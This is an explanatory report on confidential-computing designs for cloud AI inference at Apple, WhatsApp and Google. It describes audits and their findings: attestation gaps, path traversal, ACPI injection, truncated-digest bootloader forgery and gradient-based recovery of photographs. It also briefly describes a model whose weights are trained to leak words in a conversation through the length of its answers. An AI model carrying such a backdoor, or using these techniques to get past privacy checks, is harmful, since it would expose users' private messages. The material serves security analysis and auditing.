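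Two gaps remain. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software, so e590 could handle requests for weeks before anyone could examine it. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check, and the server log doesn't cover iOS, so a special iOS update for the journalist could skip the check. Dittmar and colleagues found that the versions of iOS and macOS they examined do use the PCC protocol, but this can't rule out a different version on another phone.

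### What Apple publishes and what it keeps closed

The table combines Apple's 2024 commitments with its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, which opened the research programme to everyone that October.

| | What outsiders get | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | A log entry for every release | Digests only |
| Software images | The operating system and applications of every production build, with the bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware unencrypted | Publication can follow the log entry by up to 90 days |
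| Source code | Selected components | A limited-use licence; the rest is closed |
| Virtual Research Environment (VRE) | Tools for running, changing and debugging a release on a Mac | An adapted kernel and boot process; demonstration models |
| Bounties | Up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code | Apple judges each report |

The published source includes CloudAttestation, which creates and checks the nodes' attestations, and the program on the user's device that requires a log entry. It also includes splunkloggingd, which filters the logs that leave a node. Researchers can read these parts of the code that enforces Apple's rules, but they can't rebuild the release from source to check that the two match. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple's builds are not reproducible.

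Apple also publishes reports by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on Apple's assertions about its controls over the PCC provisioning system (Apple, 2025; Apple, 2026). These reports are useful evidence about procedures, but they don't replace an analysis of the code that handles prompts.

### What a researcher can learn from a binary

A researcher who downloads a PCC image can calculate its measurement and look it up in the log. The researcher does not have to trust a compiler or build server, because they are examining the software that the nodes attest to running. In this respect, a binary is better evidence than source code that nobody can rebuild.

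The next step is disassembly, which turns the machine code back into a readable list of processor instructions. From this, a researcher can work out which programs the image contains, what permissions they have, and where they open files or network connections. Some of Apple's promises are fairly easy to check this way. If the image has no remote shell and the node refuses code from outside the image, Apple's staff can't open a shell. Confirming that no program ever keeps a prompt is much harder, because the researcher has to follow the prompt through all the code that touches it.

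The same work is quicker with the source code. A line that saves a prompt might read "write prompt to log", which a reviewer would notice at once. In the disassembly, that line is a call to a function at one address, with another address as its input. The researcher has to trace the input address back through the program to discover that it points to the prompt. Compilation also removes comments, and developers often strip out the symbols, which are the names of functions and variables. Dittmar and colleagues found no symbols in Apple's binaries. To study the software on the device, they switched off a Mac's system protection and used specialised tools to watch the programs and the messages between them. They then repeated the analysis on an iPhone made for security research.

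Researchers can answer some questions faster by running the software. In the VRE, they can send a prompt containing an unusual phrase, then search the disk and outgoing traffic for it. If the phrase turns up, the software leaks. If it doesn't, the software may still leak under conditions the test didn't create, such as a particular date or an error in the middle of a request. Tests in the VRE also can't reveal faults that exist only in the real hardware or production models.

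Comparing releases saves work once someone understands an earlier version. Tools can match the functions in two binaries and pick out those that changed, so a new function that opens a network connection would stand out. But a different compiler version can alter thousands of functions without changing what they do. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that has been there since the first release.

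### What outsiders have found

Outside researchers have published little about PCC. Dittmar and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth research except Apple's own, although others had used the Virtual Research Environment (VRE) to debug Apple's bootloader and run a virtual iPhone.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at a security company, describes the most serious published flaw, which is in how nodes start up. The first program to run on a node, darwin-init, downloads the archives that contain the operating system and services. For some types of archive, it added the file names inside to the destination folder's path without checking them. In a file name, "../" means "go up one folder", so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the node's disk with full administrator rights. The researcher exploited this in the VRE to redirect the node's telemetry,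 the operational data it reports about inference and other activity, to a server outside PCC.

According to Apple's description in *CVE-2026-20685*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, only an attacker in a "privileged network position" could exploit the flaw. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3 and paid $150,000, the maximum it had offered in 2024 for obtaining user data from such a position.

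This case supports Apple's claim that outsiders can use the material it provides to find problems. It also shows the value of source code. According to Sentry, the function that should have validated the archives' configuration was empty in the published source. A compiler may remove an empty function, and the disassembly would then contain no sign that Apple had planned a check there.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service by altering the tokens on their own devices and found that it didn't always behave as Apple had described.

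- Apple's documentation states that a node verifies that the one-time token came from the long-lived token. When the researchers mixed tokens from two Macs, their requests still succeeded.
- They could use the same one-time token between two and five times.
- The published source checks the signature on the long-lived token. The live service accepted tokens after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros.
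- Each one-time token contains a number that the device calculates as SHA-256(long-lived token ‖ salt), where the salt is a value stored alongside it. Whoever has both tokens and the salt can tell which requests belong together. Apple's source code implies that the node processing a request receives all three.

None of this exposed anyone's prompts, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. The signature result is the most relevant to the value of source code. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is switched off. If so, someone who had only read the source would have been wrong about the running service. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

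The researchers also built a chat program for PCC and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise to keep nothing, though a server could store every prompt without changing later answers.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to data centres it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its newest models, which draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, handle the most demanding tasks on Google Cloud. These servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors in confidential computing mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices still accept only software Apple has approved, and Apple says it will publish all the binaries for these servers too.

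In the original version, Apple designed the chips and oversaw the supply chain. It took high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and inspected the server again in the data centre while an outside observer monitored the process. Apple issued the server's certificate, which users' devices look for, only after these checks. Users had to trust one manufacturer for the hardware, the software and the certificates. On Google Cloud, they also depend on chips and firmware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, and on Google to run the data centres.

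Apple has added three safeguards to make up for this. One is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, kept to reduce the risk that someone adds a tampered machine. If admission depends on the ledger, an attacker who extracts an attestation key from an Intel processor bought elsewhere can't use that key to pose as a PCC node.

Apple also requires two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it. If a component needs evidence from both Intel's and Google's hardware, somebody who has stolen an Intel key can sign a false measurement, but the forgery fails without matching evidence from Google's chip. Apple doesn't name the pair of vendors for each component in its announcement. The rule is weaker if Google is one of them, because Google then makes one root of trust and also has physical access to the machines. Requiring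 two signatures also doesn't stop an attacker from reading data from a genuine machine's memory, since this requires no forgery.

The third safeguard partly addresses such attacks. The host, the software that manages the physical machine, may be able to infer secrets from side channels such as timing, so Apple doesn't rely on the processor alone to keep it out. Apple also includes the host software in the trusted computing base and applies the same rules on transparency and staff access to it. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reported that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented this as the highest of four levels of cloud AI security. According to the report, Apple considers confidential computing insufficient without transparency, non-targetability and protection of the supply chain.

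The expansion has made one layer of PCC more open. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple jointly built an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it. Intel's TDX module is also open source and has reproducible builds, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*. In these announcements, neither Apple nor Google has promised reproducible builds for the new host stack.

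Apple introduced the protections gradually during a preview over the summer of 2026, and its announcement didn't specify which were missing at the start. Apple promised that later in the year it would publish an updated security guide and give researchers access to live nodes, so they could test the real hardware.

Google's role raises some legal questions. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the protections work, Google has no readable prompts to hand over, but it might have to give officials access to the machines. InfoQ also reports that Apple has not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. A developer on Apple's forum asked in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud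 vendors* how users can find out where PCC processed a request. The measurement doesn't show the location, because the same software has the same digest in every country.

### Whether binaries are enough

Apple says that researchers can verify its promises by inspecting the images, and that users' devices enforce publication by refusing unlisted software. When Apple announced the design, the programmer Simon Willison singled out these enforceable guarantees and verifiable transparency as its most impressive part (Willison, 2024). An ordinary cloud service gives researchers neither the production software nor a way to confirm that it is running.

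Dittmar and colleagues object that closed source and irreproducible builds can hide differences between Apple's specification and its products. They cite earlier studies of AirDrop, the Apple Watch and other closed Apple systems, where a lack of public research had let trivial mistakes cause severe privacy and security problems. They still conclude that PCC shows trustworthy AI for sensitive data is feasible.

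Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, raise a different objection that applies even if the software matches its specification in every visible way. They studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. To do this, PCC has to process the raw photograph, and they asked whether it could secretly learn from the picture.

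The researchers built two small servers that imitate this task. Both resized a photograph and returned it, but one also used the photograph for a step of machine-learning training and saved part of the result. The researchers entered both programs in a simulated transparency log. For all 27 test photographs, the client accepted both servers and received identical files from them. When the researchers removed the training program from the log, the client rejected the server running it, which showed that the check worked.

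Husain and Nguyen used about 48 kilobytes of saved data per photograph to recover a 64 × 64 pixel version of each one almost perfectly. In a fully connected layer of a neural network, each neuron multiplies the input *x* by weights *W* and adds a bias *b*. Training calculates how the error ℓ changes with *W* and *b*, and for a single input the two results are related by ∇<sub>*W*</sub>ℓ = (∇<sub>*b*</sub>ℓ)*x*. Dividing ∇<sub>*W*</sub>ℓ by ∇<sub>*b*</sub>ℓ gives *x*, provided that ∇<sub>*b*</sub>ℓ isn't zero. At the median, the second server was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower than the first.

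The experiment shows that a user's device can't distinguish a harmless logged program from a harmful one. It is weaker evidence that inspecting binaries would fail, because nobody in the experiment inspected any. Apple would have to publish the harmful program's image, and a researcher could find the extra training step in it. A real PCC node would also lose the saved data at its next restart and could send out only approved logs and metrics. Husain and Nguyen acknowledge that their servers don't reproduce PCC, and they don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs.

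They also argue that full source code and reproducible builds would not be enough, because reviewers would still have to analyse the configuration, the storage and network permissions, and the model's weights, which can produce complicated behaviour that the code doesn't reveal. They recommend disabling permanent storage and outgoing connections wherever the task doesn't need them. A reviewer could then confirm a few restrictions instead of tracing every use of a photograph, and could do much of that checking from a binary.

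Apple's approach protects well against an operator who substitutes software, and it makes a special build for one user difficult to hide. Its protection against faults in the approved software depends on how many skilled people examine each release. Publishing the full source would make that work easier, and WhatsApp gave outside auditors access to the full source of a similarly designed service. The small number of published findings about PCC may mean that the software is sound or that few people have looked closely.

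## WhatsApp's Private Processing: what outside auditors found with access to the source

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them as they pass through its servers. But a language model has to read a conversation to summarise it, and the more capable models are too large to run on a phone. Private Processing is Meta's attempt to run such models on its own servers without gaining access to the messages. The design resembles Apple's, but Meta let two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, read the source code before launch, and both reports are public. Several of the flaws they found would have let Meta's engineers read messages while every attestation check passed.

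### How Private Processing works

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) describes how the system handled a summary request when Trail of Bits audited it.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token from Meta. The token shows that a request comes from a WhatsApp user, but not which one.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by Fastly, an outside network company, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
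3. Meta's gateway passes the connection to the Orchestrator, a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.
4. The Orchestrator sends its attestation report. The phone checks AMD's signature and looks for a second signature, from the network company Cloudflare, confirming that the measurement is in a log that Cloudflare keeps.
5. The phone opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the Orchestrator and sends the messages.
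6. The Orchestrator checks two more confidential virtual machines, both with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. One runs the model that writes the summary, and the other runs a model that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards.
7. The Orchestrator returns the summary.

The phone checks only the Orchestrator. It relies on the Orchestrator's code to check the machines that run the models, just as Tinfoil's customers rely on the router.

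WhatsApp's app accepts any measurement with a valid signature from Cloudflare, rather than checking it against a fixed reference value. The signature confirms only that Cloudflare logged the digest. Most transparency logs use Merkle trees, but Cloudflare's log is simpler. Cloudflare signs each entry separately, so two researchers must compare every entry to confirm that they have seen the same history. Hess and colleagues suggested computing each log digest from the previous one and the new entry, D<sub>*n*+1</sub> = SHA-256(D<sub>*n*</sub>, T<sub>*n*+1</sub>), so that researchers who agree on the latest digest also agree on all earlier entries. Meta replied that an attack would already require two companies to work together, and did not change the log.

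### What Meta promised to publish

When Meta announced the system in April 2025, it promised a third-party log of digests, the binary images of the virtual machines, and the source code of some components, including the code that verifies attestations. It also promised a technical white paper, rewards for researchers who report flaws, and an in-app record of each request a user makes.

Meta has since published the white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and revised it twice. The log exists, and the paper documents the records in the app. It also classes everything Meta logs as either "auditable" (binaries, lists of revoked software and the identities of authorised machines) or private (models and system prompts).

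Meta's commitment on binaries is narrower than Apple's. Apple offers its images to everyone, whereas Meta says it will release auditable items to "eligible researchers". Meta may also hold back an image that contains an undisclosed security fix, typically for up to 90 days. The white paper describes these releases as a commitment and doesn't show that any outside researcher has received an image.

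The paper's list of items for release doesn't include source code. Researchers can read the open-source programs that Meta built the service on, such as vLLM and a bootloader from Google's Oak project, but these don't include Meta's changes.

### The two audits

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's results. The two companies worked on the system at about the same time.

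| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February 2025, with reviews of the fixes in April and May | First half of 2025 |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days on the fixes | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 28, of which 8 were of high severity | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | None |
| Left open | 8 | 5 |

Trail of Bits spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code of the application and virtual machines. Its consultants had access to the source code, internal documents and running machines. They treated Meta's engineers as possible attackers and started the virtual machines under hypervisors they had modified to misbehave. NCC Group mostly read source code, including the code for logging, containers and the bootloader. Neither company examined AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, or the systems Fastly and Cloudflare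 run.

Neither auditor found any sign that Meta kept users' messages. Both found that phones received an encryption key for the relayed connection directly from Meta. Meta could have given one user a different key and used it to recognise that user's requests, which the relay was supposed to prevent. Phones now get the key from Fastly.

The companies also found that phones would accept old software with known flaws, provided that Cloudflare had once logged it. Bakos Lang and colleagues listed this among their most notable findings, while Trail of Bits classed it as informational, its lowest rating. NCC Group also reported that the hypervisor could attach network connections to a virtual machine, and that data might leak through them. None of the 28 titles in Trail of Bits' public list of findings, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), mentions these connections. Two experienced teams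 with the same access therefore produced different lists, although the code was changing and they may have seen different versions.

Trail of Bits dated its report August 2025 and discussed it publicly in April 2026. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, its public account, says that Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The report, however, lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved: the lack of reproducible images, and the phone's failure to check whether an attested processor belonged to Meta. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD processors and put them online, and the phone would have accepted an attestation report signed with one of those keys. Meta now logs the identities of its authorised processors, which lets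 outsiders look for machines that shouldn't be there, and it plans a cryptographic check for a later design.

The eight issues that Meta left open from Trail of Bits' list are all of low or informational severity. In one, an insider with access to several kinds of logs might connect a request to a user by its timing and region. Meta considers this difficult once many people use the service. In another, the host might infer words from how the software looks them up in memory while preparing text for the model. Hess and colleagues didn't test this. Meta promised to follow the research and keep hardening its systems against such attacks. Of NCC Group's five open findings, Meta accepted four as risks (three low and one informational) and left the fifth, also low-risk, unfixed because of planned development.

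### Flaws that a valid attestation would have hidden

Some information a virtual machine needs, such as certificates and network names, differs between servers. Meta's virtual machines read it from a disk the host supplied, and the chip's measurement didn't cover that disk. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are settings Linux passes to a program as it starts. Some of these can make a program load extra code. A Meta engineer who controlled the host could have used the file to run code inside the virtual machine and copy messages out. The chip would still have signed the expected digest, because the measured software was genuine, and the phone would have connected as usual.

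Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. Meta chose the second option for this file, so the virtual machine now accepts only a limited set of characters in the variables and rejects the dangerous ones. Reading Meta's source code was a convenient way to find the flaw, but probably not the only one. Linux keeps startup instructions of this kind in text files. A researcher with the binary image could have read them there, but someone with only the digest could not have found the flaw.

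The second flaw involved ACPI tables, which the hypervisor gives to a virtual machine to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs while it sets up devices, and the programs can read and write memory. The launch measurement didn't cover the tables, so adding one left the launch digest unchanged and a phone would not have detected it. Hess and colleagues added a table for an invented device and confirmed that it wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta fixed this with a bootloader that checks the tables.

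Access to the source made little difference in this case. The weakness came from how QEMU, an open-source hypervisor, passes tables to its virtual machines. Hess and colleagues cite earlier public research on the same kind of attack. An outsider with a suitable AMD server and Meta's image could have run the same test.

The third flaw was in how the phone checked for security updates. AMD's firmware has a patch level, which rises when AMD fixes a vulnerability. The phone rejected attestation reports whose level was too low, but the firmware itself writes the level into the report, so compromised firmware can write any number there.

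WhatsApp's app used to rely on the firmware patch level stated in the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify. It now compares that level with the one in AMD's certificate for the key that signed the report. This key depends on both the chip and the patch level, and firmware at level *s* can derive the keys for level *s* and below, but not for higher levels. If an attacker takes over firmware at level 1 and has it report level 20, the signature still comes from the level 1 key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists level 1. The old check would have accepted the report because the signature was valid, the measurement was right and the firmware appeared current. The new check doesn't cover every attack, since researchers have shown that they can extract the keys for all levels from one older generation of AMD chips.

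The source was more useful here. The missing comparison was in the app, and Bakos Lang and colleagues report that Meta considers the app's code "publicly available" because anyone can download and disassemble it. They add that checking the app's behaviour by disassembling it would take significant work. A reviewer can compare the source of a short verification function with AMD's specification and see that a step is missing, which is much harder to do with machine code.

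The fourth flaw was that attestation reports didn't contain a nonce. Each report included a digest of the server's public key, which tied it to a server, but nothing from the phone, so a server could use the same report for any number of connections. An attacker who extracted the matching private key once could run a fake server and keep presenting the genuine report. The attacker could have bought an AMD processor, run Meta's software on it and attacked it in private, because the phone checked the software's measurement and the report's signature but not who owned the chip. Each report now includes a random number that the phone sends when it connects.

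A researcher could probably have noticed this without source code, by recording the reports a phone received on two connections and seeing that they were identical. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's service in a similar way, by altering tokens on their own devices.

An auditor could have found all four flaws without the source, but would have needed Meta's images, suitable hardware or a lot of reverse engineering. Trail of Bits found them and 24 other issues in a month. Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, which deliberately supplies bad inputs or broken components, would have caught many of these issues. Such tests depend more on being able to run the software than on reading its code. In one test, the auditors changed a file so that it no longer matched its logged digest, and the virtual machine printed an error but started anyway.

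### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

Hess and colleagues gave the lack of reproducible builds a high severity rating. Beyond the usual timestamps and directory names, they were concerned that someone at Meta had compiled the virtual machine's bootloader by hand and that the deployment system fetched the finished file from internal storage. An engineer with access to that storage could have replaced the file without a second engineer's review or leaving a lasting record.

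They describe a bootloader that checks files before starting them but compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte digest. Those bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values (2<sup>32</sup>), few enough that a computer could keep altering a harmful file until the first 4 bytes of its digest matched. Comparing all 32 bytes would make the search infeasible, because there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. The altered bootloader would pass every ordinary test. If the engineer slipped it into a legitimate update, Cloudflare would log the new measurement and phones would accept it.

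This is a source mismatch, so even auditors who have read all the source must either rebuild the software or trust the company's build process. When Trail of Bits did its review, it could do neither for the bootloader.

Hess and colleagues judged Meta's images by "eventual transparency", a standard that allows harmful code to run for a while provided that somebody is likely to discover it eventually. They thought that a single engineer could have added code that nobody, including Meta's own security staff, would ever discover.

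Meta responded by automating its builds and recording which source produced each binary. Trail of Bits counted this as a partial fix. It makes it much harder for one engineer to make secret changes, but outsiders must trust Meta that the record is accurate. Tinfoil's customers were in a better position even before its builds became reproducible, because the builds were run by GitHub, a separate company.

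Hess and colleagues say that a lack of transparency about the source makes it "infeasible" for independent reviewers to detect malicious behaviour. This is too strong as a general claim, because outsiders could have found at least some of the four flaws above from the images, and a researcher found a serious flaw in Apple's servers with only part of the source. It is more convincing for deliberate sabotage, because a backdoor may need only one changed instruction in an image that contains a whole operating system. Comparing the image with a clean build would expose the change at once.

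Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that outsiders could verify the system completely only if Meta open-sourced every file and program and included them all in the attestation. They also encourage Meta to make every build reproducible. Until then, in their view, users must trust Meta to guard its signing keys and not to put malicious behaviour into its closed components or collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

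Attestation and auditable source code are both necessary. Publishing every line of code would not have stopped an engineer from changing the host's disk or the ACPI tables, since neither was part of the published software. Measuring them would have made such changes visible in the digest, but users could not have judged from the digest alone whether the measured software was trustworthy.

### Models and prompts that stay private

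Meta doesn't intend to meet NCC Group's standard for its models and system prompts. It logs their digests and shares the contents only with reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Meta defends this by pointing out that the private files contain no code, binaries or executables.

At the time of the audit, the software loaded model weights from files in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A file labelled as weights could therefore have carried a program to copy messages, and only reviewers under the confidentiality agreement could have noticed it. Meta has since fixed this by switching to safetensors, which stores only data.

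Another weakness was that the digests of private files didn't cover the files' names. The software hashed each file, sorted the hashes by file name and hashed the resulting list. Suppose that Meta logs two prompts, *L* for long conversations and *S* for short ones. The logged digest is SHA-256(SHA-256(*L*) ‖ SHA-256(*S*)). An engineer could give *L* a name that the software ignores and give *S* the name of the long prompt. If the alphabetical order stayed the same, the digest would too, but the model would receive the wrong instructions. Swapping two prompts does little harm, but reviewers might skip a file that seems to have no use, and an engineer could later rename it so that the software loads it. The report's summary describes this issue as resolved, but its tables list it as unresolved. Meta argues that private files can't run code and that its internal controls make the attack less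 feasible.

Even a file that contains only weights can affect privacy. Hess and colleagues described a model trained to give unusually long answers whenever a conversation contains certain words. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length, so a person watching the network could tell which requests contained those words. This leak could exist even if all the code were public and correct. Hess and colleagues recommended padding the answers to standard lengths. Meta agreed that the risk was low and left the issue open.

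### A private audit compared with public source

The auditors had access that the public would lack even if Meta published its code. They could question the engineers, boot the real images on Meta's machines, and find out how an engineer had made the bootloader. Meta could also fix the flaws before attackers learned of them, and the auditors then checked the fixes. One of Wilde and colleagues' interviewees worried that publishing a security fix exposes the flaw to attackers, which a private audit largely avoids.

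An audit also guarantees that someone examines the code. Together, the two auditing companies spent about 180 working days on Private Processing. Public code may go unread, and published research on Apple's servers is still sparse two years after Apple released its tools. But the auditors' time was limited. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that no such review could be exhaustive, and both companies left out most of the outside software the service depends on.

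The biggest limitation is that software changes after the auditors leave. Both companies examined code that Meta was still developing, and according to its white paper, Meta now releases a new base image every week. Some of the changes affect the auditors' conclusions. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged attacks on individual users infeasible if Meta doesn't collude with an outside company such as Fastly, whose relay hides users' addresses. For some features, requests can now travel straight to the chosen virtual machine after the connection is set up, and Meta acknowledges that this may reveal a user's address to it. Meta relies instead on choosing machines at random from a pool of a minimum size and on limiting retries. This may work well, but NCC Group assessed a different protection.

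Users also have to trust the auditors, whom Meta chose and paid. The reports give little reason to suspect favouritism, since they describe serious flaws in detail and criticise Meta for publishing too little. But users can't repeat the work or know whether Meta commissioned other reviews that it didn't publish. A sceptical user could hire a different auditor if the source were public and the builds reproducible.

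Hess and colleagues urged Meta to publish source code wherever possible, even before its builds are reproducible, because it would help researchers understand what the images are supposed to do. They also asked for tools to let researchers download an image, run it on a commercial cloud and compare its measurement with the log. For images that Meta can't release promptly because of an undisclosed security fix, they suggested that a contracted reviewer examine the changes and publicly vouch for the result. This would provide some outside scrutiny during the weeks when phones accept the new image but independent researchers can't yet see it.

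## Google's Private AI Compute: a closed system vouched for by its maker and an auditor

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on personal data from phones. Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute*, promised that nobody but the user would have access to the data, "not even Google". Google first used the service for Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and for summaries in the Recorder app.

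The service is more closed than Apple's or Meta's. Google designs the AI chips, runs the data centres, writes and signs the server software, and trains the models. At launch it published digests of the server binaries but not the binaries themselves. It also hired NCC Group, which had reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing the same year, to examine the system and publish a summary.

### The path of a request

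NCC Group's report *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of a request in more detail than Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), does.

1. The phone shows a Google server that it is a genuine device and obtains an anonymous token. Google signs the token blind, as Apple does.
2. The phone presents the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
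3. Through the relay, the phone opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server. This server is a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor.
4. The phone encrypts its data so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. Google's software on the phone already contains the matching public key. The private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google service, which uses it only for servers with a valid authorisation token.
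5. The front-end server gets that token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime first checks the server's attestation report against reference values that Google keeps internally.
6. A second group of enclaves chooses a machine with Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, and Gemini produces an answer there.
7. A third group checks the answer against Google's policies and for copyrighted text before it goes back to the phone.

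The internal servers also rely on Borg Prime to authenticate each other. Each one generates a key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs the public key after checking the server's attestation.

### Signed code and the protection of the TPUs

Google's machines run only signed, authorised software with approved configurations. Google blocks outgoing data by default, including logs and memory dumps, and allows exceptions one by one. The servers keep a user's data in memory only as long as necessary to handle the request.

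The front-end servers run in ordinary TEEs. The TPU machines instead use what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform", whose security it describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Administrators can't open a shell on these machines. Google's Titan security chip anchors an attestation chain that runs from the first changeable code up to the operating system.

A later product raises doubts about how close the comparison is. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for cloud customers in which AMD processors extend their protected memory to the TPUs. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) quotes Mark Lohmeyer, a Google Cloud vice-president, as saying that this brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google still stated in its documentation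 that customers couldn't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

Lohmeyer's statement suggests that the TPU machines in Private AI Compute depended more on locked-down software than the AMD servers did, although he was talking about chips that customers rent, and Google's internal machines may differ. If they did, the signature on that software matters even more for the TPU machines, because the chip does less to isolate the data from the rest of the machine.

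### What a phone can check and what only Google can

Google says the connection between phone and server is mutually attested. But in the chain of checks that Anderson and colleagues set out, the phone never examines AMD's signature or compares a measurement. It relies on the public key in its software and on Google to let only approved servers use the matching private key. The table shows who could check each part of the system at launch.

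| Question | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Can the server use the expected private key? | The user's phone |
| Did the phone send a request to Private AI Compute? | The user, in the phone's network log |
| Which digests has Google published? | Anyone |
| Does an AMD server run the approved software? | Google, through Borg Prime |
| Does a TPU machine run the approved software? | Google, through its internal attestation |
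| Which source code and binary belong to a digest? | Google, and auditors it admits |
| Do the TPUs themselves leak data? | Google |

AMD is independent of Google, but its signature goes to Borg Prime, and the user gets only Google's conclusion. On the user's phone, by contrast, WhatsApp checks AMD's signature itself and also requires Cloudflare's signature on the measurement. In *RFC 9334*'s terms, Google is the verifier and the reference value provider, and for the TPUs it is also the endorser.

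### What Google's signature proves

To sign a release *R*, a developer computes its digest H(*R*) and signs the digest with a private key. A machine that receives the release hashes it and checks the signature with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the private key authorised exactly these bits. The check stops both an attacker who alters the software on its way to the server and a Google administrator who tries to install an unapproved version.

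The signature doesn't prove that the authorised release is harmless. Suppose Google signs a front-end release *R*<sub>2</sub> that answers requests normally but also copies every prompt to another server. The signature on *R*<sub>2</sub> is as valid as the one on the harmless release *R*<sub>1</sub>. Google's limits on outgoing connections would not necessarily stop the copying. NCC Group's consultants report that the Private AI Compute team designed these limits to reduce accidental leaks, and that a malicious program could ignore them.

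A signature also doesn't prove that every user gets the same release. Google could run *R*<sub>1</sub> on most servers and *R*<sub>2</sub> on a few, and both would pass. Google says it publishes each application binary's digest in a public ledger before the binary handles requests. But in the chain of checks above, the phone doesn't look for the digest in the ledger, so Google itself has to enforce the rule. If Google left *R*<sub>2</sub> out of the ledger and had Borg Prime authorise it anyway, phones would connect as usual. If Google listed *R*<sub>2</sub>, outsiders would see one more digest but have no binary to examine. The relays would still make it difficult to direct a chosen person's requests to *R*<sub>2</sub>.

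When the developer, the operator and the hardware maker are separate companies, a signature from one of them can protect users from another. In Private AI Compute, Google's signature can't protect users from Google itself, though it does protect them from outsiders and from Google employees who act without permission.

Anderson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Extracting prompts would require subverting Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google's procedures for each prevent any one employee from doing this alone. Prompts could therefore be extracted only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The promise that "not even Google" can see the data is too strong unless "Google" means the company's staff rather than the company itself.

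### NCC Group's review

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture in April and May 2025, then examined selected components between June and September. In this second phase, they spent 20 person-days on the attestation and encryption code and 44 on the front-end server's source code, the relay, the transparency log, crash dumps, administrator access and the limits on outgoing connections. The remaining 15 person-days went into the public report.

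The consultants reported 11 issues, rating three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. One of the medium-risk issues was a timing side channel in the relay system. The relay hides a phone's address, but Google can still see when a phone requests a token and when an anonymous request arrives. If a thousand phones request tokens every second and an anonymous request arrives within two seconds of its token request, about 2,000 phones could have sent it. If only one phone requested a token during that time, Google can tell whose request it is. Someone who regularly uploads large documents, or always sends two requests together, would also be easier to recognise.

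The Hacker News reported that Google considers this timing attack a low risk because many people use the service at once. NCC Group agreed that the attack would be hard to carry out. But its consultants called timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, since a single insider could in principle carry one out and probably wouldn't be noticed. The system's protection against insiders is otherwise strong.

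Three weaknesses concerned Oak Session, the open-source library that sets up attested connections.

- The library put no limit on the number of waiting messages, so an attacker could exhaust a server's memory.
- It also accepted unlimited attestation data before the encrypted connection began, with the same result.
- The two sides didn't record and verify a complete transcript of the messages they had exchanged. Without one, an attacker may be able to alter part of the exchange unnoticed. The consultants could not determine whether anyone could exploit this.

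The first two weaknesses could make the service unavailable but would not expose prompts. Google was working on all three when the report appeared.

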